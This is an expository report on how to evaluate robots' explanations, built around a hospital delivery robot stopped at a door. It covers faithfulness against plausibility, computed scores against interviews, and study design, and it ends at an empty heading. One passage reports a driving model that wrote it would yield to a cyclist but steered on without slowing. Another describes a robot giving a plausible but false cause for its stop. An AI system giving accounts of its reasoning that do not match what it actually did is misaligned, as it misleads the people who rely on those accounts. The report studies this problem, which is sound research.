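# Judging robots' explanations through qualitative assessment by users and developers

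## Robot explanations and what can be judged about them

Explainable robotics is the branch of robotics that studies robots that can give people reasons for their behaviour. In this field, an explanation is anything a robot conveys in words, pictures or signals to answer why it did or did not do something. It can be a spoken sentence, a route on a screen or a light that flashes towards an obstacle. The people who receive explanations are roughly divided into users, who work with, live with or meet the robot but did not build it, and developers, who design, program, tune or debug the robot or its algorithms.

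Roboticists expect explanations to help people predict a robot's behaviour better, trust it neither too much nor too little, and get more done alongside it. An explanation can sound fine and still do none of these things, so evaluators need ways to tell good explanations from bad ones. In one family of methods, users and developers say in their own words what they made of an explanation, and evaluators analyse their answers.

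### A robot stops at a door

*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that move among people, lists hospital logistics as one of the jobs now bringing robots out of controlled industrial settings and into crowded buildings. A hospital robot might be carrying medicines from the pharmacy to a ward when it reaches a closed door, stops, and announces, "I have stopped because the door is closed." A porter is standing beside the robot, a nurse is waiting for the medicines on the other side of the door, and an engineer will go through the robot's logs that evening.

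The announcement is true, but others would have been just as true, because several pieces of software contributed to the stop. Perception software interpreted a laser scanner's readings as a closed door blocking the way. Motion-planning software, which computes the robot's path, searched for a way round through a side corridor, but someone had left a bed there, and the software found no path that kept the required distance from it. Task-planning software, which chooses and orders the robot's actions, then compared the two remaining options, waiting and returning to the pharmacy, and chose waiting because it had the lower penalty. The robot therefore stopped because of the door, the bed and the penalty an engineer had set for turning back, and it would have done something else if any one of these had been different.

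Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that developers have typically built explanation software for one function at a time, such as vision, planning or motion. On the hospital robot, such a module would report the door, the bed or the cost, depending on which function it covered.

Even a single piece of software's output can have several explanations. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) showed specialists two paths a simulated robot could take around a table to reach a shelf, and asked why a planner might return the first path when the second was the best one. The specialists' answers to questions like this included the algorithm's starting guess, the weights in its cost function, an object missing from the picture, and chance.

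Some newer robots lack these separate parts. A vision-language-action model learns to turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. If the hospital robot ran on one, its stop would come from patterns in its training data, and the engineer would have no cost figure to look up.

The word "why" is also ambiguous. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". In their example, a user asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. A good answer to "how come?" is that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning. A good answer to "what for?" is that the user will then have a cold drink to take out later. The hospital robot's announcement answers only "how come?".

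Which true answer is the useful one depends on what the listener already believes. People carry a mental model of a robot, an internal picture of how it works, and use it to predict what the robot will do. Sakai and Nagai define explanation by the gap between that picture and the robot's own. In simplified notation, let *M* be the user's picture as the robot estimates it, and let *π* be the plan the robot is really following. An explanation is needed when

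plan(*M*) ≠ *π*,

that is, when someone reasoning from *M* would expect a different plan. The explanation *ε* is then a piece of information that closes the gap:

plan(*M* + *ε*) = *π*.

Reciting *π* is not enough, because "I am waiting here" does not explain why. The porter can see the door but wonders why the robot did not use the side corridor, so for him *ε* must mention the bed. A visitor who thinks the robot has broken down needs to be told only about the door. The weak point of the scheme is *M*, which the robot has to guess but an evaluator can ask about.

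### Four things to judge

In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (2023), Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues sorted evaluation methods by what they evaluate: the content of an explanation, its effects, its faithfulness, or its timing and the need for it. Their first recommendation is that evaluators state which of these a study addresses, instead of saying that it evaluates "the explanation".

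One question about content is whether "the door is closed" gives the porter enough detail, in words he understands. There is no universal standard for this. The 2023 survey contrasts a computed score that penalises an explanation for every extra rule it uses with a study of everyday explanations in which people preferred those that named several causes. Mentioning the bed as well as the door might therefore improve the announcement or clutter it, depending on the setting. A robot's content is also hard to separate from its delivery, because a robot can point at the door, flash a light or interrupt a conversation. Most existing questionnaires come from work on software that has no body and does none of these things.

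To judge an explanation's effects, one could ask whether the porter, having heard the announcement, knows what the robot will do at the next closed door. That question concerns his mental model. Wachowiak and colleagues also count as effects any change in how well people and robot perform together and in how people perceive the robot, especially how much they trust it. These effects can move in opposite directions. An explanation that prompts staff to check the robot's decisions may slow deliveries but prevent mistakes. More trust is not always better either, because a user who learns from an explanation that the robot did the right thing for a bad reason ought to trust it less.

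The question about faithfulness is whether the closed door really stopped the robot. Suppose a low battery triggered a safety routine that halted the motors, while a separate language program, with access only to the camera image, wrote the sentence about the door. The explanation matches the closed door the porter sees, but when he opens the door, the robot stays where it is.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how far the explanation reflects the process that produced the behaviour, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to the person who receives it. The porter got a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as possibly the worst case when someone relies on the explanation for a serious decision. They hold that human judgement of an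 explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who understood the system well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. According to the 2023 survey, too, users' perceptions cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers test for faithfulness separately.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. In the original story, the door, the bed and the cost all played a part, but the announcement gave only one of these causes, though it gave that one accurately. Designers sometimes shorten an explanation deliberately to spare the listener detail. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, use "justification", by contrast, for a reason that supports accepting a decision but gives no information about how the system reached it, such as "I stop at doors to keep everyone safe."

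The difference between plausible and faithful explanations matters in practice for learned models, many of which now write out their reasoning before they act. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, digitally inserted a cyclist into a road scene and gave it to an openly available driving model. The model wrote that it would yield, but then steered without slowing down. Anyone watching could see this mismatch, but a match would not have shown that the explanation was faithful, because a model can write reasons that fit its action perfectly and not use them to compute that action. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

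The last thing to judge is timing, meaning whether anyone needed the announcement when it came. If the porter already had his hand on the door, it was unnecessary. Wachowiak and colleagues think timing matters more for robots than for most other systems. Someone checking an image classifier's output can press a button when they want a reason, but someone working beside a robot may be too busy to ask, may have a disability that prevents them from asking, or may be dealing with a robot that cannot understand the request. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of household robots, recommends that robots explain themselves when their behaviour is surprising, and then give the main circumstances behind it. Surprise depends on the observer, so a robot that waits at the same door every morning will surprise a nurse in her first week but not after that.

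### Three meanings of "qualitative"

Papers may use the heading "qualitative evaluation" for any of these four things, so readers can learn little from it about what the researchers did.

Researchers often use "qualitative" to mean that they printed a few scenes with the system's explanations next to them, which readers can judge as sensible or not. Foutter and colleagues use the word this way when they refer to "additional qualitative examples" of their driving models' responses. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, calls this practice anecdotal evidence. Each example is convincing on its own, but a collection of them is not robust verification. Users and developers outside the research team may never have seen the examples.

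Other authors use "qualitative" to mean ratings. For the RESONATE benchmark, 30 volunteers walked around near a wheeled robot and then graded its navigation on five-point scales. Trepella and colleagues call these grades "qualitative metrics" to distinguish them from measurements such as path length and time to goal. The label is understandable because the grades are self-reports of what people understand, feel or prefer, which a motion-capture camera cannot measure. But the grades are still numbers, and a two out of five does not show whether the robot came too close, hesitated too long or looked odd.

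Social scientists use "qualitative" in yet another sense. Qualitative research studies the meanings that participants themselves bring to a subject, as Johs, Agosto and Weber (2020) explain in *Qualitative Investigation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The material is typically non-numerical, such as observation notes, interviews, group discussions and written answers to open questions. Analysis usually involves coding, or labelling passages so that the researcher can group and compare them. Veling and McGinn (2021), in *Qualitative Research in HRI*, a review of such work in human–robot interaction, add that qualitative research treats what people say and do as dependent on context and open to interpretation, and does not reduce it to a single number. They had to exclude papers from their review that used "qualitative" in a different sense.

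One questionnaire can collect both kinds of human response. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated 14 statements about trust and seven about the explanations after each run, all on five-point scales, and could add a comment. The study uses the term "qualitative responses" only for the comments, and this report follows that usage. Qualitative assessment here means judging explanations from what people say, write or do, analysed for meaning and not reduced to a score. Ratings, test results and computed scores are all quantitative measures. Self-report can be either, since people can report on themselves in sentences or in numbers. An observer's notes on how the porter behaved are qualitative but are not self-report.

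### What users and developers want to hear

The porter wants to know whether to open the door and whether the robot will then move on. The engineer wants to know which piece of software stopped the robot and what values it used, for instance that the required clearance was 30 centimetres and the bed left only 26. Those figures would help the porter only if the robot also said that moving the bed would let it through.

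Rosenfeld and Richardson point out that the same explanation may be extremely helpful to a system developer and useless to a regular user. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) attribute this difference to background. Their example is a self-driving car, whose riders mostly lack the engineers' knowledge of AI and so have different needs and goals. Brandão and colleagues describe how motion planning frustrates lay users and developers in different ways. Lay users cannot see why a robot fails at its task or seems to do it inefficiently. Developers struggle to debug because the cause of a problem may lie in the algorithm's settings, its rules of thumb, the shape of the surroundings or how the robot's joints move.

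For their 2025 dataset of questions, Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 100 people online, showed them short videos of robots doing housework and written reports of a robot's day, and had them write down what they would want to ask. Of the 1,893 questions, 21.4% concerned details of what the robot had done, 12.6% its abilities and 10.7% how well the task had gone. Why-questions, the main focus of research on explanation, made up 9.8%. Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question they had written. Questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical problems and how it made sure its actions were correct were rated highest, and why-questions came second to last out of 12 categories. People new to robots asked more about plain facts, such as what the robot did or what state the room was in, while more experienced people asked more about difficult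 situations and how the robot made decisions.

These participants watched clips, averaging 35 seconds, of robots in other people's kitchens, and none of them was waiting for anything the robot was carrying. Hospital staff might well rank their questions differently. Still, the result raises doubts about judging a robot by its answers to "why". The nurse behind the door may not care why the robot stopped, but may want to know whether it will call someone if nobody comes.

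## Why evaluators turn to people's accounts instead of a computed score

An evaluator who wants to know what a nurse needs to hear from a robot can ask her. It would be quicker to have a program compute a score for the robot's announcements, for instance by counting their words or the rules behind them, and this requires no users or developers. Many researchers in explainable AI want more scores of this kind. Others interview people, though their reasons vary in quality.

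### How common qualitative assessment is

The largest count comes from machine learning, not robotics. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, covers 361 papers on explaining machine-learning models, published at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new explanation method, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, the hand-picked examples described earlier. About 58% reported a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study. Any qualitative assessment must fall within that 22%, but the figures don't give its share, since a user study may collect only ratings or test answers. The share of papers with user studies barely changed over the period.

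*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual characters that reveal their inner workings to people. The most common measure was trust, which researchers assessed with questionnaires, often using scales they had made up themselves. The other common measures were how often an interaction failed and how long a task took. Most of these studies therefore recorded people's reactions as numbers, which were hard to compare. For example, one team used "accuracy" for a robot's performance after a lesson, and another used it for how well people thought they could predict a robot's moves.

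Veling and McGinn reviewed 73 papers on human–robot interaction, all chosen because they used qualitative methods. Interviews appear in 42 of the papers, observation in 39, focus groups in 26, and analysis of texts, including free answers in questionnaires, in 12. Only seven papers set out to test a hypothesis, and those used interviews and observations mainly to illustrate or explain the statistics. Because of how the papers were chosen, the review cannot show how common qualitative methods are in the field.

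The qualitative part of a study can be as small as an optional comment after the ratings, as in the 2026 assistive-robot study described earlier. Veling and McGinn point out that free-text questions reach many people cheaply, but that the researcher is not there to follow up on the answers. For example, if a porter types "confusing", the researcher cannot ask what confused him.

In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) examined 187 papers that applied AI to practical problems and called their models explainable. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers had not evaluated the explanations at all. Another 16 papers introduced new methods and tested them numerically, and Mainali and Weber saw an "evident lack of qualitative evaluation" among these. They recommended interviews, focus groups and observation. Nauta and colleagues had earlier objected to the use of examples in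 place of numerical evaluation. The two objections can both be right, because neither a hand-picked example nor a computed score shows what users thought.

Missing evaluations are a problem in robotics too. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) found that many of the papers they reviewed were conceptual, lacked an evaluation or dealt with fairly simple scenarios. These reviews suggest that a minority of robot-explanation studies analyse what people said, though they do not give the exact share.

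### Scoring two announcements

Researchers do not agree on what makes an explanation good, so there is no shared standard for a program to check. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) reviewed the robotics literature and found no consensus even on what explainability is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva and colleagues, 2022) says a lack of standardised measurement has held the field back, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as having no standard protocols or agreed metrics.

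Wachowiak and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that computing a score requires subjective decisions about which criterion to use, how to set its parameters and how to weigh it against other criteria, even though such scores have a reputation for being objective.

A proposal by Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, makes these decisions easy to see. He suggests four scores. The first, D, is the difference in performance between the system and the logic presented as its explanation. R depends on the number of rules in the explanation, F on the number of input features used to build it, and S on how stable the explanation remains when the data change slightly. For R, he assumes that simpler explanations are better and subtracts a penalty from the system's performance:

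penalty = λ × (*n* − *c*), or zero if *n* is no larger than *c*.

*n* is the number of rules, *c* is the number allowed without penalty (one by default), and λ is the penalty for each further rule. In Rosenfeld's example λ is 0.005, so an explanation with five rules has a penalty of 0.005 × (5 − 1) = 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy.

Suppose the hospital robot can make either of two announcements. The original is "I have stopped because the door is closed." The longer one is: "The door is closed. A bed is blocking the side corridor, so I cannot go round. Waiting is better than going back to the pharmacy, so I am waiting."

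The short announcement amounts to one rule, which is to stop if the door is closed. The long one amounts to three: look for another way if the door is closed, give up on going round if a bed blocks the side corridor, and wait if waiting is preferable to returning. At Rosenfeld's example penalty rate, the short announcement receives no penalty and the long one receives a penalty of 0.01.

However, a programmer could write the long announcement as a single rule: if the door is closed, a bed blocks the side corridor, and waiting is better than returning, then wait. The penalty would fall to zero, even though the porter would hear the same words.

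Other ways of counting give different results. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists several measures for explanations made of rules, including the length of the longest rule and the number of distinct concepts. For explanations in ordinary language, Dembinsky and colleagues mention counting words or sentences.

| Announcement | Rules | Penalty (λ = 0.005, *c* = 1) | Conditions in longest rule | Words |
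|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Long, written as three rules | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 29 |
| Long, written as one rule | 1 | 0 | 3 | 29 |

Rosenfeld suggests that evaluators could combine the rule count with his other scores instead of relying on it alone. A robot that followed the short announcement's rule would stop at every closed door, even when the side corridor was clear, and would make more late deliveries. Suppose that this robot delivers on time in 90% of runs, that the real robot does so in 95%, and that the long announcement captures the real robot's logic completely. After subtracting the penalty for three rules, the long announcement scores higher at λ = 0.005, by 0.94 to 0.90. It scores lower at λ = 0.03, by 0.89 to 0.90, and nothing in the two announcements determines which value of λ is right.

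### Whether people want fewer causes

The penalty also depends on Rosenfeld's assumption that simpler explanations are better, for which he cites Occam's razor. The study of everyday explanations by Zemla and colleagues (2017) suggests the opposite.

Zemla and colleagues first took 24 explanations from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated subjects, and had 235 participants rate one each. Explanations rated as more complex also got higher ratings for quality. Since forum posts differ in many ways besides complexity, the researchers then wrote their own explanations. For each of six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy, they wrote two explanations with different causes and a third that joined the two. Of 90 participants, 75 gave the joined explanations higher ratings on average than the separate ones. No joined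 explanation was rated lower than either of its parts, but the joined explanation was rated higher than the better part by a statistically significant margin for only three of the six questions.

This evidence suggests that people might well prefer the long announcement, but the participants were reading about politics and public health at their own pace, while a porter has to take in the robot's words in a busy corridor. Their preference also didn't show that the explanations were accurate. One explanation cited a fall in China's death rate, which had actually risen slightly, and the researchers suggest that readers may have assumed the causes they read about were true.

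Other psychologists have found that people prefer simpler explanations, though not in the sense that a rule count measures. Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* reports four experiments in which people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, not fewer causes in total. Suppose the robot said that a fire drill had closed the door and made staff leave a bed in the corridor. This explanation has three causes, one more than if the robot had mentioned only the door and the bed, but only the drill is left unexplained. It would score worse on a count of all causes, but the experiments suggest that people would like it better.

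Zemla and colleagues counted unexplained causes too, and the forum explanations with more of these causes tended to get higher ratings. Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. According to *Inside Ockham's Razor*, a later paper on simplicity, studies that find a preference for complex explanations typically use different tasks and materials from those that find a preference for simple ones. Lim (2018) reports five studies supporting the idea that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, describe a trade-off in which simple explanations generally seem more probable before the facts are considered, but complex ones often account for the facts better.

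Because these results conflict, an evaluator of the hospital robot needs evidence from people in a similar setting to know whether to penalise or reward a second cause. That evidence need not come from interviews, since Zemla and colleagues got their results from seven-point rating scales.

### Other reasons for asking people

A single score for each announcement hides the differences between what visitors, porters and engineers need from it. Anjomshoae and colleagues found that only a few papers addressed adapting explanations to the person or the context. For self-driving vehicles, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze say it is uncertain how well existing methods meet the needs of the different people concerned.

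Existing scores do little to fill this gap. Nauta and colleagues sorted the computed measures in their 361 papers by the quality each was meant to capture. They list 39 papers that measured the size of an explanation, but only four that used either of the two measures meant mainly to capture its relevance to the user's needs. Evaluators could set λ and *c* separately for porters and engineers, but they would first have to learn from both groups which values suit them. Ratings would show that the groups differ, and people's own words could show what each group finds missing from the explanations.

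A score computed from an explanation's words or rules also leaves out how the robot delivers it. The same sentence can come from a robot that has pulled over to the wall or from one that is blocking a trolley, and a light that flashes towards the door contains no rules to count. Measurements of time and errors would capture some of this. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a study that related participants' facial expressions to how they used an explanation and what they thought of it, but they consider such signals much harder to interpret than answers to a direct question. The robot's body and timing are therefore good reasons to ask people about a working robot in front of them, but not to collect comments on an online video, where the robot cannot get in anyone's way.

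The best reason for asking open questions is that designers do not know in advance what people will want explained. Scores and rating scales cover only what their designers thought of. In the household-robot study described earlier, people seldom asked "why", and a team that had tested only answers to that question would not have discovered this.

Wachowiak and colleagues therefore discuss involving users before the explanation software exists. The most concrete proposal they found, by Eiband and colleagues, has five stages. The team first establishes what happens inside the system, then what users think happens, and then which parts users want explained. The last two stages cover how to present the explanation and how it should change users' mental models. At the hospital, the second stage might reveal that porters mistakenly think the robot stops because a nurse has called it off, which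 counting rules would not show.

This reason weakens as evidence accumulates. Veling and McGinn describe a team that used focus groups and free descriptions to find the categories for a later rating questionnaire. Once interviews stop revealing new complaints, ratings from a larger group may be more useful than another interview.

Scarcity of real users is a less convincing reason to prefer people's accounts, because a computed score needs no users at all. Such users are scarce in the published work. Only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues counted involved experts in the relevant field, which comes to about 5% of the papers that introduced a method. Three of the design studies in Veling and McGinn's review interviewed just one or two people. If a hospital has only a dozen porters who have met the robot, too few for most statistics, it seems sensible to learn as much as possible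 from each of them by talking at length. But interviewing them does not make them more representative than giving them a questionnaire would.

Habit and convenience are even weaker reasons, and they explain only the weaker kinds of evidence, such as three good examples picked out by a researcher or a comment box added in minutes. Interviews take far longer to conduct, transcribe and code rigorously. In robotics, habit may even discourage interviews, because Veling and McGinn say the field tends towards precise metrics and clearly defined hypotheses.

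### The case for scores

Supporters of computed scores reply that researchers need them to compare methods and to show that a claim is wrong. If one team reports that porters found its robot's announcements helpful, and another reports that nurses found its robot's announcements clear, nobody can tell which robot explains itself better. Nauta and colleagues want measures, preferably automatic ones, that would let researchers check a method, compare it with others and even train systems to produce better explanations. They cite Leavitt and Morcos, who call for "clear, specific, testable and falsifiable hypotheses" that separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the system it explains.

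Computed scores can also cover far more explanations than interviews can. Small changes to a program's settings can produce thousands of different explanations. A software update might alter every announcement the hospital robot makes, and a script could find the ones that had doubled in length. Dodge and Burnett, in *Position*, accept that asking people how satisfied they are is a reasonable way to assess one or a few explanations, but argue that to judge many, researchers need to further develop methods that assess the explanations themselves.

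Rosenfeld adds that studies with people can mislead. He cites one with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made performance worse, and he warns that researchers may design a study that confirms the value of a poor explanation. Nauta and colleagues report the criticism that users favour simple explanations close to what they already expected over ones that better reflect how the system works. Zemla and colleagues' results cast doubt on the claim that users favour simplicity, but not on the claim that they favour what they expected. Rosenfeld's D or an accuracy check against a known cause could reveal a mismatch between the explanation and the system that a satisfied user would miss.

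The argument about comparison is strong. The argument about refutation is only partly right, because a single account can refute a sweeping claim. If the designers say that every porter will know what to do after the announcement, one porter who does not think of moving the bed proves them wrong. His account cannot show whether the long announcement works better than the short one for porters in general, because that requires numbers from many people. Counting the rules in each announcement cannot show this either, only which one has more.

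Nauta and colleagues report two pieces of advice on when to use computed scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that scores work best after user studies have confirmed that people can understand the type of explanation being scored. Others recommend using them early in development, partly because testing with users too soon can stifle creative ideas. Evaluators can follow both if they use early scores only to catch obvious faults, such as an announcement that repeats itself, and wait for evidence from users before using scores to rank explanations.

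Evaluators can also get comparable numbers by measuring what people do. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on software that learns by trial and error, argues that subjective ratings alone are not enough and that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes people's behaviour. At the hospital, researchers could count how many porters move the bed.

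*Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report of a 2025 seminar on evaluation, lists both standardised metrics and context-specific criteria among its main themes. Rosenfeld's proposal allows for both, since he suggests that user studies could help set λ. For the hospital robot, someone would have to find out how many causes a porter can take in while pushing a trolley before deciding how much to penalise each additional one.

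## Setting up a study and collecting users' accounts

Before a study, it helps to write down which answers would change the team's decision. Suppose the team behind the hospital robot has to choose between the short announcement, which mentions only the closed door, and the long one, which also mentions the bed. A general question about the robot would probably get porters talking about its noise, its speed and whether it might take someone's job, which would not help the team choose. The team might instead decide in advance to adopt the long announcement if porters who heard the short one did not think of moving the bed, and to keep the short one if porters walked off halfway through the long one. These criteria determine much of the study's design. The participants have to be porters, they have to hear the announcements while they are working, and the interviewer must not mention the bed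 before they do.

A team that has not built any explanations yet has to decide which events the robot should explain, and would learn more by showing many events to many people, even if only on video.

### Real users and stand-ins

Porters know which doors are usually closed, who leaves beds in the side corridor and how long a ward can wait for its medicines, but they are few and busy. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes developing a patrol robot with the staff of a ward for older patients in Spain. Staff often had no time for questionnaires or long interviews, which may have skewed the answers towards quiet periods, and holidays, sick leave and shift changes kept changing who was there. Support from managers makes staff easier to reach but can also make them feel obliged, as with one participant who told the researchers, "I am using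 it because we have to."

Stand-ins such as students and online volunteers are much easier to find. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, the household-robot study that linked explanations to surprise, used 33 volunteers from academic institutions, most aged 25 to 34. Of the 100 people Wachowiak and colleagues recruited online for their 2025 dataset of questions, only 33 had ever interacted with a robot. This inexperience matters little for household robots, since hardly anyone has one yet and online volunteers are plausible future users. But an online volunteer asked about the hospital robot would have to imagine the porter's job as well as the robot.

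Stand-ins cannot judge matters specific to the job, such as whether a porter is allowed to move a bed, but they can still find other faults. A student can tell the team that she missed the first word of the announcement, or that "waiting is better than going back" sounds odd.

A study with real users can still leave out the people whom an explanation doesn't help. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?*, reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human–robot interaction. They found that participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that there were gaps in how researchers sampled and reported characteristics such as age, disability and expertise. A porter with hearing loss may get nothing from a spoken announcement, and a visitor in a wheelchair may not be able to get past the stopped robot.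 If neither takes part in the study, the team may conclude that only the wording needs improving.

Volunteers may also like robots more than their colleagues do. In the 2025 dataset, people with more positive attitudes to robots thought it more important that a robot could answer their questions, though the correlation was modest (about 0.33). *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), a study of 186 people, found no significant correlation between attitudes to robots and the responses people wanted from them. It is therefore unclear how much enthusiasts would distort a study of explanations, but seeking out unenthusiastic people is an easy precaution. On the Spanish ward, a researcher who interviewed only frequent users would have missed a member of staff who rarely used the robot because a colleague on the same shift looked after it.

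### A live robot, a video or a written scene

The cheapest way to present a robot's behaviour is to describe it. In the household-robot study, participants saw a still picture of a kitchen with a robot in it and read about a task and an unexpected action, such as opening the dishwasher before fetching the cups. Everyone judged the same event, and the researchers could change a detail by editing a sentence. But the text also drew participants' attention to the unexpected action, whereas a porter in a real corridor may not notice that the robot has stopped.

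The medium also affects what people want to know. In the 2025 dataset, 36% of the questions about the written reports were about the details of the robot's actions, compared with 16% of the questions about the videos, where viewers could see many of the details for themselves. The videos prompted more questions about the robot's abilities. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that written reports may suit studies of people who check on a robot after it has finished, while videos may suit studies of people who work alongside it. By that reasoning, a written scene would be a fair test for the engineer who reads the hospital robot's logs in the evening, but a poor one for the porter who works alongside the robot.

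Videos can show participants many kinds of event. The 186 participants in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* watched 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do. They then indicated whether and how they wanted the robot to communicate, with options that included explaining why, apologising and asking for help. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot acted normally and successfully. The other responses suited a narrower range of situations.

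This seems to conflict with the 2025 dataset, in which why-questions came second to last in importance. But the dataset's videos showed few problems, and participants compared why-questions with other questions, not with apologies. People may well want to know why a robot has just failed, but may be more curious about what else it can do after watching it fold a shirt.

A high rating in an online study is also weak evidence that people will ask for explanations at work, because saying that a robot should explain itself takes no effort. When Gebellí and Ros later left their robot running on the ward, staff could press a button for an explanation after dealing with an alarm. They pressed it after 12% of alarms about the robot's own failures and 1% of alarms about patients or doors. One of them said of explanations for the patient and door alarms, "if not, I'm not interested either." However,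 the alarm screen already showed a picture of what the robot had detected, so staff may often have had all the explanation they needed.

A live robot can explain itself to the person it has just affected. For *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. The robot tried to attract passers-by. When people came over, it showed them a picture of the moment it had chosen whom to address and explained that choice. Because participants had interrupted their day to take part, the researchers asked only one prediction question and left out questions about age, background and opinions. They collected 92 usable answers, probably mostly from students, but no accounts of what participants thought of the explanations.

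A staged encounter is a middle option between showing people a video and leaving a robot in a hallway. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), participants fetched medical supplies while a robotic crash cart, a trolley for emergency equipment, told them where to find each item. The researchers did not warn them that the robot might make mistakes, and afterwards asked how they would have preferred it to respond. Keeping the failures secret preserved the surprise, which is worth doing in a study of explanations because in the household-robot study each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise roughly tripled the odds that someone wanted an explanation. A hospital team could stage a blocked corridor in the same way, as long as the robot carried no real medicines and the researchers told everyone afterwards that it had been staged.

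If a live robot is not available, the team should at least show people an image of the robot it is studying. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people a picture of one of three robots and asked what explanations they would expect from it. Most answers for all three robots implied that the robot could think, perceive or want things, but the more human the robot looked, the more such answers people gave. Using a picture of a humanoid could therefore lead the team to write explanations such as "I wanted to go round" for a robot that does not look human.

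### Before or after the explanations exist

A study held before the explanations exist can still affect what the robot records. If porters say they need to know what is blocking the side corridor, the engineers can have the software identify the obstacle and record it. Once the robot is finished, the team may find that it stored only "no path found", so they cannot reword the announcement to say that a bed was in the way.

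The drawback is that participants have to judge something they have never encountered. Gebellí and Ros argue that people with little experience of robots cannot give useful requirements at the start of a project, and recommend letting them try a simple prototype where they would use it. A researcher can steer the prototype and trigger its messages by hand, which is a version of the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person does some of the work that participants attribute to the machine. This lets porters respond to an announcement in a corridor before anyone has written the software behind it. But the operator can see the bed, and if the finished robot's sensors cannot tell a bed from a laundry trolley, porters will have approved an explanation that the robot cannot give.

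Once the explanations exist, porters can react to their actual wording, timing and mistakes. Their first reactions may change, though. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that people may first ask what a robot can do and later ask why it is behaving differently from usual. Asking the same porters again after a few weeks would show whether an announcement they had welcomed now annoyed them.

### Interviews

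In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a short list of open questions but can reorder them and follow up on what the participant says. For the hospital robot, the researcher might start with "Tell me about the last time you met the robot," then ask what the porter was doing, what the robot did and what the porter did next. Starting with events gives the porter something definite to describe and makes it easier to notice when a later opinion doesn't fit those events. Useful follow-ups are "What makes you say that?" and "Can you give me an example?"

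Leading questions suggest an answer, and many evaluators write them without meaning to. The table gives some for the hospital robot, with possible repairs.

| Leading question | What is wrong with it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did the announcement help you understand why the robot had stopped? | A polite porter will say yes. | Why do you think the robot stopped? |
| Would it have helped if the robot had mentioned the bed? | The porter now knows about the bed. | What else, if anything, did you want to know? |
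| How annoying was it when the robot got in your way? | The porter may not have been annoyed. | What was it like having the robot there? |
| Was the announcement clear and short enough? | A "no" could mean unclear, too long or both. | What do you remember of what the robot said? |
| Do you trust the robot more now that it explains itself? | The wording implies that the porter should. | What will you do the next time it stops at a door? |

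The interviewer should finish these open questions before playing the long announcement and asking the porter to compare it with the short one. If the comparison came first, the team could not tell whether the porter would have thought of the bed unprompted.

Porters may soften their criticism if the interviewer built the robot. After months of working with the staff, Gebellí and Ros could not tell whether their good relations had made it easier or harder for the staff to voice criticism. A colleague from outside the project could do the interviews instead, but might miss the technical meaning of a remark that an engineer would understand.

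Faulty memory can also distort users' accounts. For *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), researchers interviewed healthcare workers, patients, engineers and others who had spent 14 weeks designing healthcare robots together, and asked them to rate how promising such robots had seemed before the project and how promising they seemed now. People who have changed their minds may misremember their earlier views, so a team that wants to measure change should also ask the question at the start. For the hospital robot, users will probably recall more detail in an interview on the same day than in one at the end of the month.

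### Thinking aloud

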